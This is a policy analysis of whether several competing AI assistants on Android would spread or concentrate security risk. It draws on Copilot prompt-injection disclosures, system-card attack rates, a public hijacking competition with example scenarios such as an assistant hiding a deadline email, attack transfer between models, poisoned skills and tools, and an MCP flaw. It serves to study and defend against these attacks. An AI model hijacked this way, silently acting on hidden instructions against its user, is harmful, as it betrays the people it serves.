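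Microsoft's Copilot has had similar flaws. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the personal version that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. The attacker could then extract personal details and the contents of past conversations, even after the victim had closed the chat. Apple's filing attributes the attack to a malicious email with hidden instructions, but in Varonis' account the instructions came in the link, which could arrive by any channel. Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and fixed it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The business version was unaffected, but in June 2026 Varonis disclosed a related flaw in that version, which Microsoft rated critical.

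Another Copilot flaw gives Apple's argument its best support. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), one click could make Copilot search a user's connected Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar accounts and send what it found to an attacker. In a test, it retrieved a password from an email. The attack didn't need a defect in Gmail, since the user had authorised Copilot to read the mail. To network security tools, the theft looked like Copilot fetching a web page, which is the problem Apple describes with cloud transfers.

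A flaw in Microsoft's assistant exposed data stored by Google, and Google could not fix the flaw. The user had to wait for Microsoft, which received the report in December 2025 and released its patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that criminals had exploited the flaw in those eight months. No mandate was involved, because Google already lets users connect their accounts to outside services. The Android decision will create many more such connections and extend them to data and controls on the phone itself.

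These cases show that p1, the risk from the assistant people already have, is well above zero, and that even Google and Microsoft can take three to eight months to deal with a serious report. They don't show whether incumbents' assistants are more or less secure than their rivals', because researchers concentrate on products with hundreds of millions of users, where a discovery earns attention and sometimes a reward. A small assistant may have no published flaws only because nobody has looked for them.

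### How much better have assistants become at resisting?

The risk from deceived assistants also depends on how quickly developers are reducing it. The best public figures are in system cards, the reports AI companies publish about their tests of new models. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers attacks on an agent that operates a web browser. VentureBeat reported that, with the model's reasoning mode on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

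In the next version, Opus 5, the browser agent resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it included. However, Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

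Defences against prompt injection have not improved steadily. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic’s system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and criticised Anthropic for reporting its own quietly under a reassuring headline. By 1 September the decline had reversed on at least one measure, with Anthropic describing Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

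The gap between 31.5% and 0.5%, measured on the same model without and with its maker's safeguards, may matter more for the mandate than the trend. A rival assistant could run on an excellent model from Anthropic or OpenAI and still be easy to hijack if its developer left out equivalent protection. Regulators and users therefore can't tell much about an assistant's safety from its underlying model, and honest providers with poor security become another source of deceived assistants.

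A success rate per attempt also can't be used as a yearly risk, because an attacker can send many emails. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 different emails would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an assistant that detects one trick will probably detect it again, and most users will never face 100 skilled attacks. But a rate that looks negligible in a system card can still matter when an attacker can easily try again.

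The companies also test different things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks through connected services that OpenAI already knew about, so a good score there can't be compared with a browser agent's record against other attacks. Apple cites a public competition in which 13 leading models faced the same test and all proved susceptible. The tests in the system cards also involve browsers, connected accounts and coding tools, whereas Google's certifiers will need to know how an assistant with permission to act in every other app on an Android phone responds to a hostile notification.

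## Does reliance on one assistant make failures larger?

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected more than 1.4 million Windows machines in under a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*. The next month, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a paper by seven security specialists, blamed outbreaks like this on Microsoft's dominance. It noted that Windows had 94% of the US consumer market, so a worm that got into one computer could exploit the same flaws in nearly all the others. The paper called the result cascade failure.

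Backups such as a hospital's spare generator protect against chance breakdowns, but they do little against a worm, which will also infect a spare computer that has the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only using different kinds of software would limit the damage, just as a farmer who plants several crops will not lose them all to one blight.

Geer and colleagues traced the monoculture to lock-in. Microsoft connected its programs through undocumented interfaces that competitors could not use, which made it hard for customers to leave. DFRLab also links deliberate incompatibility to monoculture. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces, and proposed that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. They also expected openness to make the interfaces safer, since engineers take more care over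 a component that must work with unfamiliar software than over one used only with their own company's products. Apple takes almost the opposite view of new interfaces, and neither side has measured the effect.

The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had already pressed the US and EU authorities to act against Microsoft, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after co-writing the report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

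The Android decision resembles only part of the 2003 remedy. It opens interfaces but sets no limit on Gemini's share of users, so it will reduce monoculture only if many people switch.

One of the seven, Bruce Schneier, later had doubts about the argument. Schneier (2010) pointed out in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of its billion or more possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings and updates. Phones running Gemini will also have different apps and permissions, so a malicious calendar invitation would not work on all of them. A break-in at the provider's servers could reach many more people, because it might not depend on anything on the phone.

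### One assistant or ten

Suppose 100 million people use one assistant, and each year there is a 1% chance that something compromises it for all of them. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 million, or 1 million users a year. That average comes from losing all 100 million users in about one year out of 100 and none in the other years.

If the same people are divided equally among ten assistants, each with its own independent 1% risk, the expected loss is still 1 million, because each person's risk is still 1%. The chance that at least one assistant fails rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, but a single failure reaches only 10 million people. The chance of two or more failures in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible.

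So if every victim counts the same, diversity has no benefit. It helps if one very large failure is worse than many small ones that hurt the same number of people in total. The last column of the table illustrates this by assuming that harm grows with the square of the number of victims, so an event ten times as large does a hundred times the harm. The true relationship between harm and the number of victims is unknown.

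| Arrangement of 100 million users | Expected yearly loss | Chance of any failure | Chance of 90 million or more victims | Harm if large failures count extra (one assistant = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant, 1% risk | 1.0 million | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Ten equal assistants, 1% each | 1.0 million | 9.6% | Almost zero | 11 |
| As above, but one keeps 91 million users | 1.0 million | 9.6% | 1% | 83 |
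| Ten equal assistants, nine of them with 3% risk | 2.8 million | 24.7% | Almost zero | 35 |
| Ten at 1% each, plus a 0.5% risk common to all | 1.5 million | 10.0% | 0.5% | 61 |
| Ten at 1% each, plus a 1% risk common to all | 2.0 million | 10.5% | 1% | 111 |

If the nine entrants are less secure than the incumbent, with a 3% risk each, the expected loss nearly triples and some assistant fails about every four years. Anyone who counts victims equally should then prefer the single assistant. On the measure that penalises large failures, the ten assistants together still do about a third as much harm as the single one. The entrants' risk would have to reach about 7% each before the ten did more harm.

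A common cause of failure is more damaging to the case for diversity. If there is a 1% risk that something compromises all ten assistants together, a near-total disaster is as likely as it was with one assistant. Users also suffer each assistant's separate failures, so diversity no longer helps on either measure.

That comparison assumes that opening access to rivals creates the shared risk, for example through a flaw in an interface that Google writes for them. If the same flaw would have existed with Gemini as the only assistant, the single assistant's risk would be about 2%, and a near-total failure would still be half as likely with ten assistants.

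The row in which one assistant keeps 91 million users may be the most realistic for the first few years. A mandate could produce nine working competitors and still leave most users on the same assistant.

### Different brands, shared parts

Products that look different can share a component that few users have heard of. Many Java programs, for example, use a free component called Log4j to log their activity. In December 2021, its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation released an emergency fix for Log4Shell, a critical flaw that Alibaba's cloud security team had reported the month before. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it affected services including Apple's iCloud and the game Minecraft.

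Those two services have different owners, staff and purposes, yet both had the same flaw at the same time. Within days of the news, attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable systems on a large scale. A shared component also has an advantage, since one set of fixes could protect every service that installed them.

Rival assistants on Android could share a flaw in Gemini Nano, in a model that several of them buy, or in a function that Google opens. Such a flaw would act like the common cause in the table, and users could not learn of it from the assistants' names.

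Models that different companies train separately can still make the same mistakes if they learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for models that sort cases into two classes. If a model gets a particular case wrong 10% of the time, three models trained on independent data will all get it wrong only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). When models share data, retraining can produce one that gets the case right if the error came from random choices during training. Retraining helps little if the data contain no examples of that kind of case, and the developers then need more data. A new style of hidden instruction that appears in nobody's training data could therefore defeat several assistants.

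### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent failure of a shared product involved no attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Blames 2009 EU Agreement For World’s Biggest IT Outage* describes disruption to hospital appointments and tens of thousands of flights. The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity the fateful tradeoff underlying the CrowdStrike incident* (2024) reports an estimated $5 billion in damage.

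CrowdStrike's software uses a driver, code that runs in the Windows kernel, to look for signs of attack. The company frequently sends the driver new instructions about what to look for. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), the driver tried to read from an invalid memory address. When an ordinary app does this, Windows can close it and keep running. Kernel code has the highest level of trust and can't just fail and restart, so the whole computer crashed.

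Security companies accept this danger because kernel drivers can monitor the entire system, can start before most malicious software does, and are harder for an intruder to disable. Microsoft uses kernel drivers in its own security products for the same reasons.

According to *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown*, a Microsoft spokesperson nevertheless pointed to a 2009 agreement with the European Commission, in which the company agreed to give makers of security software the same level of access to Windows that it had itself. On this account, Microsoft could not close the kernel to outsiders as Apple had done on the Mac, so an interoperability commitment helped cause the crash. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, sees the same trade-off between interoperability and security in Article 6(7) of the DMA, because a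 platform cannot know in advance which vulnerabilities it will create by giving outsiders access.

Microsoft had promised equal access, which did not have to mean access to the kernel. It could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered everyone the same safer interface. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities*, the undertaking required Microsoft to document its interfaces unless doing so created security risks.

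Microsoft's design choices also pushed vendors to run code in the kernel. Sophos, a competitor of CrowdStrike, explains that Windows requires a security company to supply a kernel driver before its product can register as antivirus software and switch off Microsoft's own. Windows offers no interface outside the kernel for some of the detailed monitoring that Sophos does.

Microsoft's claim is still partly right. Building an equally capable interface outside the kernel is difficult, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* defends kernel access as standard practice that benefits customers. The undertaking did rule out the quickest fix, which was to shut rivals out of the kernel while Microsoft kept its own access. But the Internet Governance Project overstates the undertaking's role by tracing rivals' access to changes that Microsoft made to Windows Vista in 2009. Vista had been on sale since 2007,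 so outside companies were working in the kernel before the undertaking existed.

Google faces a similar design choice on Android. It must give rivals the same access Gemini has, but it has some freedom over how that access works, and it could make both Gemini and its rivals use a safer interface. The technical danger is also different, because rival assistants will run as apps outside the kernel. A faulty update to one shouldn't stop the phone from working, though it could still lead the assistant to delete or send the wrong things.

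The outage supports both arguments about mandates. An outside company with deep access disabled its customers' computers, and Microsoft did not stop it. But CrowdStrike had about 20% of its market, and by Microsoft's count the crash affected less than 1% of Windows machines. Computers protected by other security companies kept working. If Microsoft had been the only supplier and had released an equally bad update, many more computers could have failed. Yet even that small share was enough to ground flights, because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations whose computers failed together. The harm from an assistant's failure may likewise depend on who uses it as well as on how many people do.

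A provider can also limit such failures, even without competitors, by sending each update to a small group first. Microsoft blames the spread of crashes like this one partly on the absence of safe deployment practices. Gradual release works because the provider controls when each update goes out. It would do much less against a malicious email, which an attacker can send to everyone at once.

### When variety helps the attacker

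Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the usual warning about monoculture is misleading. The two computer scientists had studied the problem for the US Air Force, which wanted nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Their workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead.

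Their reasoning depends on how attackers get in. Many attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer, and Birman and Schneider thought these were probably the most common. Experts can thoroughly check one standard configuration, but not thousands of different ones. The equivalent mistake on a phone is giving an assistant too much access, as most people in the survey Apple cites did. Someone who sets up three assistants has three chances to make that mistake.

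Other attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and a monoculture does make these worse. Birman and Schneider wanted to counter this with artificial diversity, in which every copy of a program does the same job but arranges its data differently in memory. An attack that relies on finding something at a particular address then fails on most machines. In 2006, Microsoft announced such a feature for Vista, which gave Geer a sense of "total vindication", according to eWeek.

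This form of diversity is unlikely to help against indirect prompt injection, because the model reads a sentence hidden in an email the same way wherever the phone stores it in memory. Birman and Schneider similarly warned in 2008 that artificial diversity could not stop attacks that exploit the intended behaviour of a shared interface. They described every successful standard as a monoculture. App Functions, which will let every assistant call tasks in Gmail and Calendar, could become such a monoculture.

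Diversity is a weakness against their last group of attacks. Computers on an internal network often trust one another, so an attacker who controls one can use it to reach the rest. If all the computers are different, the attacker can look for the easiest one to break into. Schneier likewise says that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component.

This could happen between assistants on a single phone. Suppose a weak assistant can add calendar events and a stronger one reads them. An attacker who hijacks the weak assistant could plant instructions for the strong one in an event, and the strong one might treat the user's own calendar as trustworthy.

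How far a failure spreads therefore depends heavily on whether people use different assistants or each use several, and a mandate permits both. If ten groups of people each use a different assistant, a failure in one doesn't harm the other nine groups. If everyone installs all ten, every user is exposed to every assistant's flaws, as in the earlier calculation for someone who adds assistants, and a single failure can again reach the whole population.

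Variety also requires money and expertise. Schneier thinks one system run by experts can be much safer than two run by people who know less about them. The benefit may also be limited because there are too few suppliers. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation using ten operating systems with no common code would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems. If three independent assistants split the 100 million users equally, one failure would reach about 33 million of them.

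### From hiring to security

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without an accident or attack. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including any mistakes.

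Suppose the algorithm ranks Anna first, Carl second and Beth third, when Beth is really better than Carl. The first firm hires Anna and the second hires Carl. If the second firm had used its own evaluator, it might have noticed that Beth was better. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this effect can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Under their conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally choose, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

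The proof needs two main conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking. These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in all. In one model, sharing makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, it can help.

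The losses can also be small. In an example with three candidates, the shared algorithm reduced the total quality of those hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk.

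The theorem does not apply directly to phone assistants. Its second firm suffers because the first has already taken a candidate, whereas one person's assistant can block a malicious email without making it harder for anyone else's to do the same. As in the theorem, though, private and collective interests can conflict. Each person may sensibly choose the safest assistant, and together they may create a target so large that attackers put most of their effort into it.

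Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the fear that a shared hiring algorithm will shut the same people out of every job. They reply that firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so the same number of people will be left without one whichever algorithms the firms use. This is a good answer for hiring, and roughly for lending, where banks have a certain amount of money to lend. It fails for security because the number of victims isn't fixed, so an attack that works on everyone can harm everyone.

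They also accept that a single algorithm may be easier to game, but note that a job applicant facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and learn to beat its system. An applicant needs only one job, so that may be enough. An attacker who learns to beat one of ten assistants with equal numbers of users reaches only a tenth of the users, so this objection to monoculture is stronger in security than in hiring.

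They also reply that one algorithm can combine the judgements of many. In their hiring simulations, a single system that averaged every firm's estimates did best. Firms using separate estimates were close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further back. Google could do something similar by having several different models check each action before Gemini takes it. That could make a successful attack less likely, but it would not make one smaller, because every user would still depend on the same combined system and the same company's servers.

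Another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and learn from the results, gives some support to competition. Separate groups that kept their information to themselves identified the better option more often than one group that shared everything, because unlucky early results could lead the whole sharing group to reject it. Similarly, companies trying different defences against prompt injection might discover one that a single provider would have abandoned too early. But they add that a single large platform can also experiment, and many do.

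Their doubts about independence are the most serious challenge to the argument that a mandate will spread risk. Human recruiters share prejudices, and hiring algorithms learn from overlapping data, so separate decision-makers tend to make the same mistakes. Language models also learn from overlapping data. If one email could hijack eight of the ten assistants in the example, it could reach 80 million people, and the second row of the table, which shows almost no harm, would not describe the real market.

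## Do different assistants fail in different ways?

Having ten brands of assistant limits the damage from an attack only if the attack fails on most of them. That depends on transfer, which is how often an attack made for one model also works on another. Researchers have often measured transfer between models, but rarely between finished products with all their safeguards on.

### A contest to hijack 13 models

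*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition, apparently the one that Apple cites. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine companies.

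The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, and the reported success rates cover 37 of them. In some the assistant used tools such as email, and in others it edited code or operated a screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox, and has to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the assistant took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

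Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and every model failed some of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack in all 37 scenarios for Gemini but in only 13 for Opus.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored similarly on a test of advanced science questions, but attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half as often as attacks on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think that resistance depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are. Some assistants are much harder to hijack than others, but that alone doesn't make their failures independent.

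### Strong models' weaknesses are widely shared

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten.

| Model the attack had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
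| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The figures in the top row are higher than they look, because language models vary in their responses and an attack that worked once may not work again, even on the same model. When the team reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, roughly half or more succeeded. So an attack that had beaten Opus was about as likely to work on a competitor's model as a repeated attack was to work again on the Claude or GPT model it had already beaten.

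Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Vulnerable models are also susceptible to simpler attacks that better-trained models resist. One template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 versions.

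The assistants also failed in different ways. Claude and GPT models were relatively susceptible to text that imitated the formatting of system messages, while models with publicly available weights had other weaknesses. The team published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed commercial models.

The competition gave attackers advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their additional filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning modes. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single attempt, not a forecast of real incidents.

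Other limits affect the transfer results more directly. Participants put uneven effort into different models, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the totals. Participants could also adapt a trick that had worked on one model to the next, which would make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are. The highest transfer rates come from only 44 attacks on Opus.

The models also date from 2025. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added for the transfer test, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of attacks may explain part of that difference, because the collection included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

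### Do attacks still transfer between newer models?

Attackers can also use software to generate attacks, and the results depend on the method. One method, GCG, uses the internal calculations of an openly available model to build a string of text that makes the model obey. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings built this way on a small Qwen model. A version designed to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model and 36.0% on a larger Qwen, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These strings seem to exploit quirks of one family of models, so using a variety of models is a good defence against them.

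Variety gives much less protection when an attack exploits the way agents work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack through skills, which are add-on files with instructions for a task. The attack splits its malicious content between files so that each looks reasonable. Versions refined on one model succeeded on others between 79% and 97% of the time. *SEAL* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with the tools an agent uses. Triggers prepared on open models still worked against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Triggers made for Qwen worked well on the more vulnerable Llama models, but transfer in the other direction was weaker, as in the competition. Both attacks require the agent to load a poisoned add-on, which is harder to arrange than sending an email.

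Some attackers now train a language model to write the hidden instructions. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes models trained this way on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub. Their attacks also worked in shopping and everyday tasks, including against models they had not trained against. Such tools also complicate comparisons between companies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, was trained against Claude models, so its success rates on different models are not strictly comparable.

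### How many attacks would it take?

Transfer rates describe what one attack can do, but an attacker can send several. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure that allows for this. For a group of M models, let k be the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of them. The group's systemic adversarial robustness is:

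k / M

If one email can defeat all ten assistants in the earlier example, the score is 1/10, or 0.1. If defeating all ten takes a separate email for each, the score is 1. Two groups of equally secure models can have very different scores because the measure depends on how much their weaknesses overlap.

Finding the exact value of k would take far too long, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. Their program searches for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. A better search might defeat all the models with fewer attacks, so the method can make a group look more diverse than it is.

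They first tried it on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with varied designs and training were harder to defeat together than near-copies were. They then trained 20 varied programs on digits labelled by a single "teacher" program. Each program was still about as hard to fool, but an attacker needed noticeably fewer attacks to fool 85% of them. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that models can come to share weaknesses without becoming individually weaker.

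AI developers routinely use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, because it is a cheap way to improve a model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested its effect on two groups of language models by training them on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks they needed to defeat every model in the group.

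| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models: five Qwen, one Llama | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the damage to the more varied group, and Claude Opus caused most of the damage to the other. Even before distillation, about two attacks were enough to defeat half of the eight models.

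Some of the decline may have causes other than shared weaknesses. The researchers count a model as defeated if it complies with a harmful request even without an attack, so extra training that makes a model refuse less often would also lower the number. In a separate test on ten very small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3%, but the shared measure fell by 15.0%.

The experiments also tested jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model answer a dangerous request, rather than instructions hidden in someone's email. The models were small and open, and the attackers could use their internal calculations. The results are good evidence that distillation can spread weaknesses, but the numbers in the table can't be applied to commercial assistants.

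They do show why partial independence may not protect much. If four messages are enough to defeat eight assistants, an attacker may be able to put all four in one email. Finding four messages takes more work than finding one, but once someone has found them, sending the extra text takes almost no effort.

### Do models make the same ordinary mistakes?

Assistants can also fail without an attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public collections, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the smaller collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have led them to agree a third of the time. In the larger collection, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

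In the smaller collection, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, after Kim and colleagues allowed for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

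Later studies mostly confirm the pattern, including for newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Google's own Gemini models had almost the same correlation with one another, 0.40. For the six leading judges as a group, the average was 0.44. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

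n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six judges (n = 6) with a correlation of 0.44 (r) are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions, about safety, where the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of openly available models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher figure when it compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But forecasting errors overlap partly because everyone is surprised by the same unlikely events, so 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident mistakes,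 though it used only 46 questions and not every result was statistically significant.

Whether using different assistants spreads risk depends mostly on how often they fail on the same task. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats joint failure and agreement on the same wrong answer as separate quantities.

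Assistants can differ greatly in which questions they get wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models, and those that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. So even when most models share a misconception, some users' assistants will usually avoid it, although nobody may know in advance which ones.

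*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found much less overlap between leading models and openly available ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 on the main set of questions. A rival assistant built on an open model might therefore make quite different mistakes from Gemini. But open models were generally easier to hijack in the competition, so a developer that chooses one for independence may have to accept weaker security.

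### One protocol under many products

Different models can still fail together if they connect to other software in the same way. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for linking AI models to tools and data. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* disclosed a weakness in the official software kits developers use to add MCP to their products.

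An MCP tool can run as a program on the same computer as the assistant. To start it, the kit executes a command from the assistant's configuration. If a product lets outsiders influence that configuration, they can substitute their own command and take control of the computer. OX Security ran commands on six companies' live platforms this way. It lists Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Microsoft's VS Code and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf as vulnerable. These competing products can run on different models, but they had all adopted the same protocol.

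OX asked Anthropic to fix the design, for example by allowing only approved commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Anthropic holds each developer responsible for checking what goes into the configuration. Some developers have since patched their own products, so protection is uneven. A change to the official kits would have reached every developer who updated them.

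OX, which sells software that detects the problem, estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, not that they have been broken into. An attacker also needs a route into each product's configuration, so one message can't take over every product. Of the five coding tools, only Windsurf could be compromised without any action by the user. The shared design made the same kind of mistake possible in every product, but how serious it was depended on the product.

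### One company's models under rival assistants

Assistants with different names may also depend on the same company's models. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Viticci (2026) reports in *iOS and iPadOS 27* that the new Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 in September.

Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, explains that Google uses "Gemini" for both its models and its assistant, and that Apple's assistant is a separate product. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's Amar Subramanya describes four of Apple's models as trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Refining a model on another model's outputs is distillation, the process that spread weaknesses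 in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' experiments. Apple also runs its most capable model on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

None of this proves that an attack on Gemini would work on Siri. Apple did its own training and built its own software around the models, and there seems to be no published test of whether attacks transfer between the two assistants. Siri AI also won't compete on Android, and Pritchard (2026) reports in *Gemini-Powered Siri* that Apple has left the EU out of its release. The case still matters because Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, chose to build on a competitor's models. Smaller developers of Android assistants have even more reason to buy a model than to train one, and several may buy the same one.

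The Android decision could add to this dependence by letting rivals use Gemini Nano, which would save a small developer the cost of running a model on servers. If five assistants use it to summarise incoming email, one hidden instruction might corrupt all five summaries, even if the assistants use different models to decide what to do next. The decision doesn't require anyone to use Gemini Nano, and developers will probably choose between it and their own model based on cost and performance.

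### How much independence can users expect?

The competition's transfer rates allow a rough estimate for the ten equal assistants with 100 million users between them. Suppose an attacker finds a message that hijacks the most resistant assistant and works on each of the others 44–81% of the time. On average, it would hijack between five and eight of the ten and reach 50 to 80 million people. Variety would still protect 20 to 50 million users who would have been exposed if everyone had used the same assistant, but full independence would have limited the victims to 10 million.

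A cruder message that works only on weak assistants would affect fewer people, but mostly because the other users have stronger assistants. If all 100 million had used the strongest one, the message might have affected nobody. When weak models fail on most of the attacks that defeat strong ones, and on many others, spreading users across all the models can cause more harm than putting everyone on the strongest.

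However, nobody can be sure which assistant is best, or that it will still be best after the next update. Google's model came last in the 2025 competition, and Simula found that newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had lost some of their resistance. A market with several strong assistants therefore offers some protection against a bad choice or a bad update.

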